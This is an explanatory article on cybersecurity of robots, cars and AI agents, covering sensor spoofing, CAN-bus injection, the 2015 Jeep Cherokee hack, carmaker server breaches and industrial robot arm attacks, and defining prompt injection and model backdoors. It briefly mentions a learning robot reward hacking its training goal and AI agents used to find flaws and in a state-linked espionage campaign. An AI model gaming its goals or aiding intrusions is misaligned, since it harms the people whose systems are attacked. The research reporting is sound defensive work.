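# Cybersecurity vulnerabilities of AI and robotic systems: hacking, cybercrime and cyberwarfare against autonomous technologies

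## How robots and AI systems can be attacked

Robot and AI security is the part of computer security that deals with machines that sense, decide and act with little human supervision. These include cars, factory arms, walking robots, household robots and drones, as well as software agents, which are programs built on a language model that read documents, send messages and run other programs for a user. All of these run on ordinary computers and share their weaknesses. They add sensors, which take in signals from anyone nearby, and learned models, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of rules written by a programmer. Most also have motors, so a break-in can injure someone.

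The threat model of ROS 2, which is widely used free robot software, defines a robotic system as one or more general-purpose computers connected to sensors or actuators (devices that produce physical motion). Each connection gives an attacker a possible way in. Security engineers use the term "attack surface" for all the points where an outsider can feed data or commands into a system.

### One command, from sensor to motor and out to the maker

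An attacker can target a robot's sensors without a password, needing only a place from which light or sound can reach the machine. Household robots use microphones and cameras to take in requests and their surroundings. Many robots also carry lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of research relevant to humanoid robots, lists experiments in which researchers gave voice assistants commands by inaudible ultrasound or by laser through closed window glass. In another experiment, sound at the right pitch disrupted the gyroscopes of drones.

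A learned model then turns the raw signals into words and objects. Attackers can change what the camera sees, or tamper with the training data or the model file before the maker installs the model. Next, a planner breaks the task into steps. In some newer robots the planner is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Anyone whose speech or writing reaches the VLM can try to steer it.

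A robot's parts exchange messages through software called middleware. In ROS 2, which uses a messaging standard called DDS, programs publish messages under named topics and other programs subscribe to them. An unsecured installation doesn't check who is publishing, so an intruder on the robot's network can send a movement command that looks just like one from the robot's planning software. ROS 2 offers encryption and authentication, which checks who is sending a message, but Surve and colleagues found that robot builders use them incompletely, partly because they slow messages down.

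The motor controller converts each command into electric current and corrects it hundreds of times a second or more. This speed makes the controller vulnerable to even brief delays. In one experiment in the survey, programs competing for the processor delayed the balance loop of a small research humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, by microseconds, and the robot fell. A security check that takes a full second will identify the cause only after the robot has fallen. The firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware, sits below the controller. If a debugging port is left open under the casing, a person with a few minutes alone with the robot may be able to replace the firmware.

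The first opening outside the robot's body is the wireless link. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by IOActive, a firm that sells security tests, describes a powered exoskeleton that accepted 177 Bluetooth commands, including motor control, from any device within 70 metres. The maker replied that it was not taking reports of flaws, and IOActive mentions no repair. The phone app is another opening, since it may contain passwords that anyone can extract. Both the app and the robot connect to the maker's servers, known as the back end, where one stolen password may give access to a whole fleet. The update server is the most valuable target, because whoever controls it, or can imitate it to a robot that does not verify the maker's digital signature, can put new firmware on every unit.

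A software agent has a similar but shorter chain. It gets its input from web pages and e-mails instead of sensors, and acts through the tools it is allowed to use instead of motors.

### Three kinds of weakness

Many of these openings come from ordinary software flaws, such as a missing password check, a memory error or an unsigned update. The worst flaws give an attacker root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system, or remote code execution, which is the ability to run a program on someone else's machine over a network or radio link. A publicly known flaw usually receives a CVE number, an identifier in a catalogue that the Mitre Corporation launched in 1999. For example, CVE-2018-5268 is a memory error in version 3.3.1 of the image-processing library OpenCV that a specially built picture file could trigger. Flaws of this kind have a definite cause in the code, which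 the maker can usually remove with an update.

Attacks on sensors can work even when the software has no flaws. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, so the software works correctly but on wrong data. Software updates can't stop someone from shining a laser at a lidar, so defenders check whether sensors agree with one another and whether successive readings fit the laws of motion. Surve and colleagues cite a check across consecutive lidar frames that caught more than 98% of spoofed objects. However, researchers mostly test such defences against one type of attack at a time, and an attacker may combine several.

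Learned models have weaknesses that can't be traced to a faulty line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, catalogues these weaknesses, and three of them recur throughout the cases.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned model misread it. When the alteration is a printed pattern that works in front of a camera, researchers call it an adversarial patch.

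Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. The model receives its owner's instructions and the text of a stranger's email as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so routine testing tends to miss it.

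The same file can carry more than one kind of attack. A doctored image may exploit a memory error in the program that opens it, or it may open normally and cause the AI model that processes it to produce a wrong output. A software update can fix the memory error, but it doesn't correct the model's mistake.

### The seven layers of a humanoid

Surve and colleagues narrowed 530 papers to 89 and sorted the 39 attacks and 35 defences they found into seven layers. They took the idea of layers from the OSI model, which is the standard way to divide up network communication.

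| Layer | What it does | An attack from the survey | A defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, power, mechanical structure | Unsigned firmware on an industrial robot's control panel | Hardware that starts only signed firmware |
| Sensing and perception | Turns light, sound and motion into data | Timed infrared pulses that create phantom obstacles | Comparison of several sensors |
| Data processing | Merges sensor data, runs fast control loops | False satellite signals that shift an estimated position by over 10 metres | Rejection of readings that contradict the estimate |
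| Middleware | Carries messages between parts | Forged messages that issue commands | Authentication and encryption |
| Decision-making | Plans and reasons | A hidden trigger in the model that steers a robot arm | Worst-case check of each action before it runs |
| Application | Task scripts, outside interfaces, updates | Commands to robots left open on the public internet | Signed scripts, access limits |
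| Social interface | Speech, gesture, people's trust | A robot that talked every participant into plugging in an unknown USB device | Spoken warnings before risky requests |

The order is useful because damage spreads through it. New firmware loaded through a debugging port in the physical layer can bias the robot's estimate of its own posture, which then misleads the planner without a further break-in. Most studies in the survey covered only one layer, so they could not have shown this. Much of the evidence also comes from work on other systems. The phantom obstacles come from work on lidar, the forged firmware from a factory arm, and the gyroscope attack from drones. Surve and colleagues infer that a humanoid with similar parts has similar weaknesses, which is reasonable but weaker evidence than a test on a humanoid.

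Surve and colleagues also turned the table into a score. Each attack has a weight, its likelihood times its impact, and each defence has an effectiveness between 0 and 1 against each attack. Several defences combine as 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…, so two that each stop half of the attempts together count as stopping three quarters. The weighted average came to 79.5% for Digit, a humanoid for warehouse work, 48.9% for Unitree's G1 EDU and 39.9% for SoftBank's Pepper. These scores are based on datasheets and documentation, not on test attacks against the robots. The formula also assumes that defences fail independently, which is doubtful because an intruder with root access can switch off several at once. Varying the inputs by up to 25% changed the scores by only a few points, but this did not test the assumption of independence. Surve and colleagues advise against using the scores to rank dissimilar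 robots.

### How severe is a flaw that can injure someone?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual measure for individual flaws, rating them from 0 to 10. Version 3 was still the most widely used in 2025, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), and it classes scores of 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The two main parts of the score are exploitability and impact. Exploitability is the product 8.22 × V × C × P × U, where V stands for the route of attack, C for its complexity, P for the privileges it needs and U for any user action it needs. Impact measures whether the attacker can read data (a loss of confidentiality), change it (a loss of integrity) or put the system out of service (a loss of availability).

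In *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) score a flaw in some educational robots from the firm Robotis that lets anyone on the network move their joints without a password. Exploitability comes to 3.9 and impact to 5.2, and the sum, rounded up, is 9.1, which is rated critical even though these robots are mostly toys. The calculation leaves out the harm a robot could do to a person, so the same flaw in a surgical robot would also score 9.1.

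Physical access causes a second distortion. CVSS gives a remote attack a V of 0.85 and one that requires touching the machine only 0.2, which makes sense for servers in locked rooms but much less for a robot in an airport. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show the effect in the car industry, whose security standard offers CVSS exploitability as one way to rate how feasible an attack is. A physical attack can never score above 0.91, and every score up to 1.05 counts as "very low". Extracting a key shared by a whole fleet through an open debugging port therefore gets the same rating as extracting a key from a hardened chip.

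The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), which Mayoral Vilches and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends the CVSS formula. In the basic case, danger to people raises the score by about 2.7 points and danger to the surroundings by about 1.2. Physical access is weighted at 0.62 for a robot in a public place, 0.4 in a restricted one and 0.2 for an isolated robot. Exploitability also rises with the age of the flaw, to penalize makers who leave it unfixed. The toy robots score 7.7 under RVSS, down from 9.1 under CVSS. A flaw in older software for the VGo, a telepresence robot, rises from 8.8 to 10. Version 3.0.3.52164 does not have this flaw.

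The direction of these changes is sensible, but the weights are judgements, and the paper tests them on four cases. In one, a ROS 2 program fails to quit on a certain type of processor. This scores 0 under CVSS and 5.9 under RVSS, because the scorers assumed the worst possible consequence for people. It is hard to see how an attacker would be involved. The proposal came from Alias Robotics and IOActive, which both sell robot security.

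CVSS version 4.0, released in 2023, partly accounts for physical safety. The maker may fill in a safety entry, but under FIRST's official specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, this entry never changes the score. A hospital or factory that uses the machine can enter its own safety value, which does affect the score if a major injury or worse is predictable. The published score therefore does not reflect the risk of injury until somebody recalculates it. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL*, add that only a fraction of CVEs had a version 4.0 score by March 2026. For AI agents, *SkillVetBench* (2026) notes that CVSS also has no entry for how easily planted instructions can hijack a model, so a dangerous text may score low.

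### Attackers, and accidents that look like attacks

A severity score does not identify who would use the flaw, so analysts write a threat model, which states what the attacker can reach, knows and wants. Breier and Hou distinguish five kinds of access to a car: by the owner, by a workshop, by a stranger with minutes or hours beside the vehicle, by an analyst who buys an identical part and studies it at leisure, and remotely. The analyst is easy to overlook, but if every unit contains the same secret, buying one is enough to attack them all. Threat models also distinguish white-box attacks, which use knowledge of a learned model's internal values, from black-box attacks, which do not.

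Researchers attack robots and AI systems to find flaws, publish them and, in many cases, win customers. They own the robots they test and can spend months on each one, so their results show that an attack is possible but are little evidence of whether anyone has carried it out on a victim. Criminals want money, which favours cheap methods that work on many machines at once. States want intelligence or military advantage, and can pay for jamming equipment and long preparation. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major public case of an attack on humanoid robots.

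AI is narrowing the gap in resources. IOActive reports that an AI agent, guided by people, found 38 flaws in three consumer robots, starting with only each product's name and access to it. The agent's developer, Alias Robotics, has an interest in that result. Muth and Margraf cite a September 2025 espionage campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic, in which a group presumably working for a state used Anthropic's coding agent for 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

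A malfunction can cause the same harm as an attack. In June 2016 an industrial robot at the Ajin USA plant in Alabama restarted and killed a woman, with no attacker involved. Engineers therefore distinguish safety, which is protection against accidents, from security, which is protection against people who mean harm. Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. One of the 39 "attacks" in the humanoid survey is reward hacking, which requires no attacker because the learning robot itself finds a useless way to satisfy its training goal.

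Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the evidence whether a collision was an accident or an attack. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied safety filters, programs that correct a humanoid's movements when it comes too close to an obstacle. The filters they tested consider only the present step. The attacker is an ordinary user who may ask the robot for things, such as someone in a hospital ward. By requesting a well-chosen errand in the middle of another task, the attacker brings the robot into a posture from which the filter cannot find a safe way to continue. The method succeeded against all seven filters in simulation and made a real Unitree G1 collide. The robot's records would show a polite request followed by a collision. The attack does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of weakness, since the attacker exploits no coding error, sends no false signal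 and deceives no learned model.

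## Cars: from the 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack to carmakers' servers

In 2010, researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending their own messages over its internal network. Critics replied that anyone who could plug into a car could just as well cut a cable. A year later the same groups broke into a car remotely, but they published few details and did not name the car, and carmakers kept raising the same objection. After Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over the steering and brakes of a Prius from inside the car, Toyota answered that the industry's concern was attacks from outside and that it believed its own systems were secure.

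Miller, then at Twitter, and Valasek, of IOActive, set out to overcome the objection. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how they reached the driving controls of an ordinary 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. They had compared the designs of many models and picked the Jeep because it fitted their budget and had many wireless entry points, a simple internal network and driver aids that let a computer steer and brake.

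### Why one part of a car can impersonate another

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, which run systems such as the brakes, the power steering and the parking assistant. They exchange messages over a shared pair of wires, the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus. Each message consists of an identifier and at most eight bytes of data. The identifier gives the message's subject, such as engine speed, and its priority, but not its sender. Every unit receives every message and acts on those whose identifiers are relevant to it.

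The brake unit therefore cannot determine whether a request to brake came from the collision-prevention unit or from the radio. Some of the Jeep's messages end with a checksum, a number that the sender computes from the other bytes. But a checksum is designed to catch transmission errors, and computing it requires no secret key. Miller and Valasek found the formula in the parking module's firmware and could then put a correct checksum on any message.

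An attacker impersonating a unit still has to contend with the genuine unit, which keeps sending messages. In the Prius this hardly mattered, because the brake unit acted on whichever of the contradictory messages arrived more often, so flooding the bus was enough. The Jeep's designers handled this better by having the brake unit turn collision prevention off altogether when it detected the contradiction.

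### From the phone network to the brakes

Miller and Valasek got in through Uconnect, the Jeep's entertainment unit, which was made by Harman and had its own connection to Sprint's mobile network. Programs inside the unit exchanged requests through a messaging service that required no password. This would have been tolerable if the service had accepted requests only from those programs, but it also accepted them from outside the unit. Miller and Valasek first reached it over the car's Wi-Fi, within a range of about 32 metres, then found that it was also reachable over the mobile connection. They had expected Sprint to block traffic between its customers' devices, but it did not, so Valasek in Pittsburgh could contact the Jeep in St. Louis.

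After that, taking over the entertainment unit required little skill, because the service included a function that ran any command a caller supplied with root access. The two researchers could read the car's location, turn up the radio, set the fan and put a picture on the screen. They could not yet operate the driving controls, because the unit's main processor could not send CAN messages.

A second chip in the unit handled those. The main processor could rewrite this chip's firmware to install updates, and Miller and Valasek used the same route to load an altered version that passed on messages of their choice. This was the laborious part, but it gave them access to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, because the entertainment unit was connected to each. One bus served the engine, brakes and steering, and the other served comforts such as the air conditioning.

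The researchers used ordinary messages to control the turn signals, door locks and rev counter. The more dangerous functions required diagnostic messages, which mechanics use in workshops. One of these stopped a fuel injector, and another started the brake-bleeding procedure, during which the brakes do not work. Most control units ignore diagnostic messages once a car is moving faster than 5 to 10 miles per hour (8 to 16 km/h), so these attacks worked only at low speed.

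Miller and Valasek could also control the steering only at low speed. Automatic parking uses ordinary messages to turn the wheel, but the real parking module would have sent messages that conflicted with their forged ones. They silenced the module by putting it into diagnostic mode, which was possible only when the car was moving slowly. They pointed out that an attacker who could forge the car's speed reading might get around this limit. Their attack did not require fooling the car's cameras or any other sensor.

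Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* retells Wired's July 2015 account of a test drive. Researchers cut the Jeep's transmission and later disabled its brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch.

Miller and Valasek also estimated how many cars were vulnerable, using a method that biologists use to count animals. The fewer animals from a first catch that reappear in a second, the larger the population is likely to be. One scan of Sprint's network found 2,695 vehicles and only 21 duplicates, which their formula converts to about 382,000 vehicles, give or take 89,000. The flaw was also wormable, meaning that one infected car could have found and infected the next without human help. Miller and Valasek did not write such a worm, and asked readers not to.

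### The recall

Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, knew about the open port before Miller and Valasek reported it. An outside tester had found it nine months earlier, in January 2014, according to the chronology that the company's American arm, FCA US (2015), gave the road safety regulator. The company closed the port in new 2015 models from July 2014. Owners of cars already on the road got no update until 16 July 2015, five days before Wired's article appeared.

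The regulator then asked for a formal safety recall, and Sprint blocked the port across the country on 23 July. Sprint's change was the fastest and most effective fix because it ended the long-distance attack without any action by owners. Attackers could still use Wi-Fi from about 30 metres away, but only against the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to the car's hot spot, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017). Miller and Valasek described a second short-range route, through a small private phone mast.

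The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, nearly four times the researchers' estimate. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the recall included 2015 models that had left the factory after the company began closing the port. Fiat Chrysler mailed owners USB drives with the new software. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists the recall as completed on 537,305 vehicles by October 2015 and on 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 (98.6%) by July 2017.

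Fiat Chrysler never conceded that the cars had a defect in the legal sense. It argued that the attack had required expert knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. Developing the attack did require these, but it had to be done only once, on a Jeep that anyone could buy, and the finished attack needed no physical access to the victim's car. The company's software update closed the port and tightened the firewall. Like Sprint's repair, it was meant to keep attackers out, and neither repair gave the CAN bus a way to check where a message came from.

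### Thieves at the headlight

Criminals have exploited that same gap without a radio link. In July 2022 thieves in London stole a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a security researcher. They had pulled the bumper away to reach the wiring behind a headlight. Tabor worked out the method with Ken Tindell of Canis Automotive Labs, a firm that sells protection for CAN networks, and they published it in 2023. A headlight in a modern car has its own control unit, so its cable carries the CAN bus. The thieves' device, hidden in the case of a portable speaker, connects to that cable, imitates the unit that checks the key, and sends the other units a message that a valid key is present. They then let the thief unlock the doors and drive off.

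The technique is known as CAN injection. Its entry for the 2021 RAV4 in the public catalogue of flaws, CVE-2023-29389, records that thieves had used it and lists no repair. A lasting remedy would be for the car's electronic units to sign their messages with secret cryptographic keys, so that the engine would ignore forged messages, sent through the headlight cable, that the car's key is present. Nguyen Dinh (2026), in *When Cars Get Hacked*, written for the security-testing firm Synack, still counts CAN injection among four common attacks on cars.

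Devices that dealers add can make cars more vulnerable. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* reports that at least 2.2 million cars, most of them from dealerships in Southern California, carried an alarm that an attacker could use over Bluetooth to unlock the doors or immobilize the engine. This was a research finding, not a report of thefts. The alarm's maker released new firmware on 20 July 2026, and Yu, Wei and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, tell owners to install it.

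There is no publicly confirmed case of criminals taking over the steering or brakes of a car in traffic. FCA US said it knew of no unauthorized remote access to any of its cars outside research. When NHTSA, the regulator, opened its inquiry into the recall in 2015, it had no crashes or injuries on file, and the only entry was the researchers' own demonstration. Both statements are old, and an attack that left no trace might be mistaken for an ordinary accident. Still, the lack of cases makes sense, because thieves want cars that drive and it is hard to see how criminals would make money by crashing them.

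### Through the carmaker's servers

The Jeep attack took several months and worked on one model of car. An attacker who gets into a carmaker's servers can skip most of that work, because the servers already have permission to send commands to the cars. In November 2024 the security researchers Shubham Shah and Sam Curry found a flaw in Subaru's Starlink service that exposed customers in the United States, Canada and Japan. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that with a customer's surname and postcode, or just a number plate, an attacker could unlock or start a car and read a year of its movements, accurate to within 5 metres. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

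In early 2026 the same two researchers did something similar to two carmakers at once, which they agreed not to name. Both carmakers managed customer logins with the same identity software, ForgeRock's OpenIDM. Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* attributes the breach to an administration console that still accepted the default password printed in the documentation. A web application firewall, which rejects suspicious requests, protected the console, but Shah and Curry bypassed it. They then ran their own code on the login servers, changed a test customer's e-mail address and password, and logged in through the normal app.

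The researchers could have done this to any customer on those servers. The owner might not have noticed, because the owner's app stayed logged in and the researchers could divert its notifications. They gained the same access the app gives the owner: the car's location and condition, the locks, the horn and lights, and remote engine start and stop. They could not control the steering or brakes. Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password* quotes them as saying that a server may accept a command without the car obeying it, so they checked each result with the owner standing beside the car. These checks don't show whether the stop command would affect a moving car.

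Both carmakers closed the hole about two hours after the report and changed the affected passwords. The researchers did not mention malicious use in either of their two accounts, or say whether anyone had looked for it.

In the second account, Shah examined the Australian systems of one of the two carmakers in July 2026. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* reports that the maker had left administrator credentials in a file included in its Android app. The credentials were supposed to work only on a test system, but they worked on the real one. Starting from a number plate, Shah and Curry could reset the owner's password, skip the second login step and unlock the car. According to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra guessed addresses on the server until it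 found an unprotected one that allowed password changes. iTnews, which spoke to Shah, reports a fix within hours, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Shah's own post gives no date for one.

Because many customers depend on the same servers, one default password exposed every customer of two brands. For the same reason, the flaw could be fixed centrally, without mailing USB drives to owners and waiting for them to plug them in.

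### The Volkswagen ID.4 and its slow repair

Flaws inside the car still take much longer to fix. In November 2026, PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian security company, showed journalists from The Times how it could break into a Volkswagen ID.4 over Bluetooth. From a computer outside the car, its researchers tracked the vehicle, read messages and contacts on a connected phone, and recorded a conversation through the microphone meant for emergency calls. They also controlled the heating, wipers and sunroof, according to Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026).

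PCA got in through four flaws, which it calls PerfektBlue, in Bluetooth software that OpenSynergy sells to several carmakers. It also confirmed the attack on one Skoda and one Mercedes-Benz entertainment unit. heise online's *PerfektBlue* gives two of the flaws CVSS scores of only 5.7 (medium) and 3.5 (low), but chained together, the four let an attacker run code on the entertainment unit. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* describes how PCA then gained wider access through an administrator account without a password and used two more flaws to get deeper into the car.

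The attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, and someone in the car has to accept a pairing request. PCA warns that in some devices an attacker may be able to reach the flaws before pairing, depending on how the carmaker set them up. Autotypos' *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026), on a presentation of the same research at a conference in Bonn, describes a version of the attack that started from inside the car. Volkswagen maintains that the steering, brakes and accelerator were out of reach and that nobody was ever in danger. PCA demonstrated nothing that contradicts the claim about the controls. But a stranger who can follow a driver's movements and listen to the cabin is also a danger, which Volkswagen's assurance does not cover.

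Judging by the dates, Volkswagen appears to have taken longer to fix the flaws than the 18 months Cybernews reports. PCA reported them to the company on 19 June 2024. OpenSynergy sent out corrected software that September, but some carmakers did not get it until June 2025. PCA published its findings a month later. The update for the oldest affected ID. models began to arrive only in November 2026, 29 months after PCA's first report and 16 months after publication. Volkswagen says it fixed newer versions quickly, but for older ones it had to change an existing update schedule and repeat its security checks.

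Clubic's *Écoute de l’habitacle et suivi GPS* (2026) reports that the remedy depends on the car's software version. Cars with version 3 receive 3.9.1 over the air, those with version 4 have to visit a workshop, and those with version 5.0 or later, but earlier than 5.6, also update over the air. Version 5.6 and later are not affected. German press reports say several hundred thousand cars are affected. Volkswagen has announced no recall, whereas the Jeep flaw, which did give attackers access to the brakes, led to one within days of becoming public.

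### Counting the flaws

Entertainment units also dominated Pwn2Own Automotive 2026, a contest in Japan in which the security company Trend Micro pays researchers to break into car equipment. Over three days in January, researchers demonstrated 76 different flaws previously unknown to the makers and won $1,047,000 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). Thirty attempts on the first day revealed 37 of the flaws, Childs reported that evening.

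The main targets were chargers for electric cars and entertainment units from Sony, Kenwood and Alpine. Kovacs (2026), in *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*, reports that the highest prize was $60,000, for an attack on a fast charger through its charging plug. Another team put the video game Doom on the same model. A third took over a Tesla's entertainment system by plugging in a USB stick. The contest is good evidence that skilled people can find many such flaws when someone pays them. However, the results do not reliably indicate where a car is weakest, because the organizer chooses the targets and sets the prize amounts. Childs's results also do not show how many of the 76 flaws the makers have since fixed.

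Srijita Basu and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology analysed 413 flaws in automotive software reported between 2022 and 2024 and compared them with data from a decade earlier. The older flaws were mostly in the systems that control the vehicle directly. Since then, the share in phone apps, websites and cloud servers has almost tripled, and more of the flaws are rated serious or critical, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl. Basu's team also found that intruders still get in with unchanged factory passwords, as Shah and Curry did.

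The increase is plausible, but its size is hard to interpret because Chip.pl gives no starting share. A near-tripling could mean a rise from 5% to nearly 15%, or from 25% to nearly 75%. Reported flaws also depend on where researchers look. Few cars had a phone app ten years ago, and a website is cheaper to test than a braking system, so a larger share of flaws in apps and servers doesn't necessarily mean that brakes have become safer.

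The totals vary even more with the method. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (2025), also from Gothenburg, covers 1,663 flaws from 2018 to September 2024. PCA, which sells its services to carmakers, counted 345 new ones in the second quarter of 2026, 30% more than in the first, and the number of severe ones rose from 75 to 161. PCA's count for those three months is nearly as high as the number Basu's team analysed for three years. Some of the difference may be a real increase, but it is so large that the two groups probably also disagree about what counts as a flaw in a car.

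## Factory robot arms: altered settings, open network services and ransomware

In the robots that weld car bodies, the computers inside the control cabinet trust one another's messages, a weakness much like that of the CAN bus. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), describes how an intruder could exploit this trust. All six researchers belonged to the Politecnico di Milano, and one also worked for the security company Trend Micro.

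Their robot was an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that can lift 6 kg and works inside a cage. In its control cabinet, a main computer interprets the program and plans the path, and a second computer drives the motors. The operator uses a teach pendant, a portable touchscreen with a joystick, to program the arm and move it manually.

### Who could reach the robot

The study's threat model covers attackers who want to introduce small defects into products, damage machines or injure workers, halt the plant, or steal production data. It assumes they have technical skill but no inside knowledge. They hardly need inside knowledge, because ABB offered the controller's firmware for download, together with a simulator that shares most of its code, and a second-hand arm of the same model with an older controller cost between $13,000 and $28,950.

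Some attackers have physical access, such as an operator with the pendant or a contractor who plugs a laptop into the cabinet. Others come in over the factory network. A few robots could be reached directly from the internet. Search services that index internet devices listed 28 industrial robots with an open file-transfer service, including an ABB controller with its password check turned off. Makers also service robots remotely through industrial routers, and a search for a single brand, eWON, found 1,044 routers. Quarta and colleagues found a way to bypass the login on an eWON router, and the company has since fixed the flaw.

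They also sent questions to 50 robot specialists. Of the 20 who answered, fewer than half considered a cyberattack on an industrial robot realistic. The sample is too small to represent the industry.

### Five ways to misuse an arm

The researchers took over the main computer from the network without a valid password. Ordinary software flaws made this possible, including memory errors and a built-in password that owners could not change. The researchers then described five attacks specific to robots.

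The first attack alters the control parameters. The controller repeatedly compares each joint's measured angle with its target angle and corrects the difference. A number called the gain sets how strongly it corrects. When Quarta and colleagues halved the gain of one joint and had the arm move in a straight line, the tool strayed less than 2 mm from its normal path.

A simplified example shows how even less than that can ruin a part without setting off an alarm. If the motor's speed equals the gain times the error, the arm trails its target by its speed divided by the gain. At 50 mm per second and a gain of 100 per second, it lags by 0.5 mm, which the programmer has allowed for. Halving the gain on one joint doubles that lag to 1 mm, so the joints no longer keep step and the tool can run 0.5 mm off its line. A rail 8 mm wide in a groove 8.4 mm wide has only 0.2 mm of play on each side, so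 it would no longer fit if the tool cut the groove that far off. An alarm set for a lag of 3 mm would not go off, and engineers can't set it much lower because a healthy arm moving at 200 mm per second already lags by 2 mm.

Anyone who measures the groove will find the fault, but a weak weld is harder to see. Quarta and colleagues point out that a weak weld in a car body could have tragic consequences.

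In the second attack, the attacker changes the calibration data, which the controller uses to compensate for known errors in its position sensors. False data makes the controller correct an error that does not exist, so the joint moves unexpectedly. A controller that supervises speed and position can detect this and stop the arm, but an attacker who repeats the change can keep the robot out of service. In the third attack, the attacker rewrites the robot's program, for example to add a small defect to every workpiece.

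The fourth attack deceives the operator without changing how the robot operates. The pendant accepted firmware without a digital signature, so the researchers loaded a version that displayed "motors off" and manual mode while the motors were on and the robot was in automatic mode. An operator who trusted the display might walk up to an arm that could start moving at any moment. The emergency stop on this model is wired electrically and would still work, but a person may not press it in time.

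The fifth attack changes the robot's real state without the operator's knowledge. The IRB 140 has a keyed switch for choosing between manual and automatic mode. ABB's YuMi, which works beside people without a cage, uses software instead. The researchers had no YuMi to test and inferred the danger from its code.

The researchers carried out the gain change and the false display on real equipment. For the most destructive attack, in which the arm would drive its joints past their limits, they prepared the files but did not start the robot. A technician who normally operated the robot confirmed that the settings would damage it, so the evidence for that damage is expert judgement.

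ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws the researchers reported. Versions 5.15.13, 6.04 and 5.61.07 of its RobotWare software fix the memory errors. Some weaknesses in the startup process are hard to remove completely without breaking it. ABB said the poor protection of its password file was intentional, because it saw user accounts mainly as a way to prevent mistakes. In a companion report, *Rogue Robots* (2017), the researchers singled out ABB among the makers they had contacted for its readiness to respond.

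### IOActive and the six makers

In January 2017 Cesar Cerrudo and Lucas Apa of IOActive warned six makers of nearly 50 flaws in home, business and industrial robots. SecurityWeek reported that the two researchers had tested the robots' apps, software and firmware without acquiring the robots, and had not searched in depth.

Their most serious example concerned the arms of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of "cobots", robots designed to share a workspace with people. IOActive's *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes how six flaws together allowed an attacker on the network to change the arm's safety limits and disable its emergency buttons. Installers often write the checksum of the safety settings on the robot so that later changes can be detected, but the altered settings produced the same checksum. IOActive demonstrated the attack in the maker's simulator with the robot's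 real control program, which is good evidence about the software but did not test a physical arm.

*Vulnerabilities found in commercial robots haven't been adequately addressed yet*, an August 2017 Reuters report in Firstpost, gives most of the makers' replies. *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, gives Universal Robots' reply.

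| Maker | Reply in August 2017 |
|---|---|
| Rethink Robotics | Had fixed all but two flaws, both in education and research versions |
| SoftBank Robotics | Had fixed the flaws |
| UBTech | Had dealt with every concern that did not limit its developers |
| Asratec | The flaws were in sample programs for hobbyists |
| Universal Robots | Monitored possible vulnerabilities; its products underwent "rigorous safety certification" |
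| Robotis | No comment |

Apa could not check Rethink's statement. After reviewing updates from the other five makers, he believed that none had fixed anything. Universal Robots mentioned its certification, but Quarta and colleagues noted that the safety standards for industrial robots at the time did not cover deliberate attacks, so certification was little evidence of protection against hacking. In 2026, IOActive counted two makers that had promised fixes and never delivered them, and one flaw that a maker had patched after more than a year. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had used the flaws.

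In March 2018, Cerrudo and Apa cast doubt on SoftBank's reply by demonstrating ransomware on its small humanoid robot, NAO. Ransomware is malicious software that locks files or machines until the victim pays. The two researchers reported that their attack also worked on the larger Pepper, which greets customers in shops. SoftBank had sold more than 30,000 NAO and Pepper robots in total, according to IOActive (2018).

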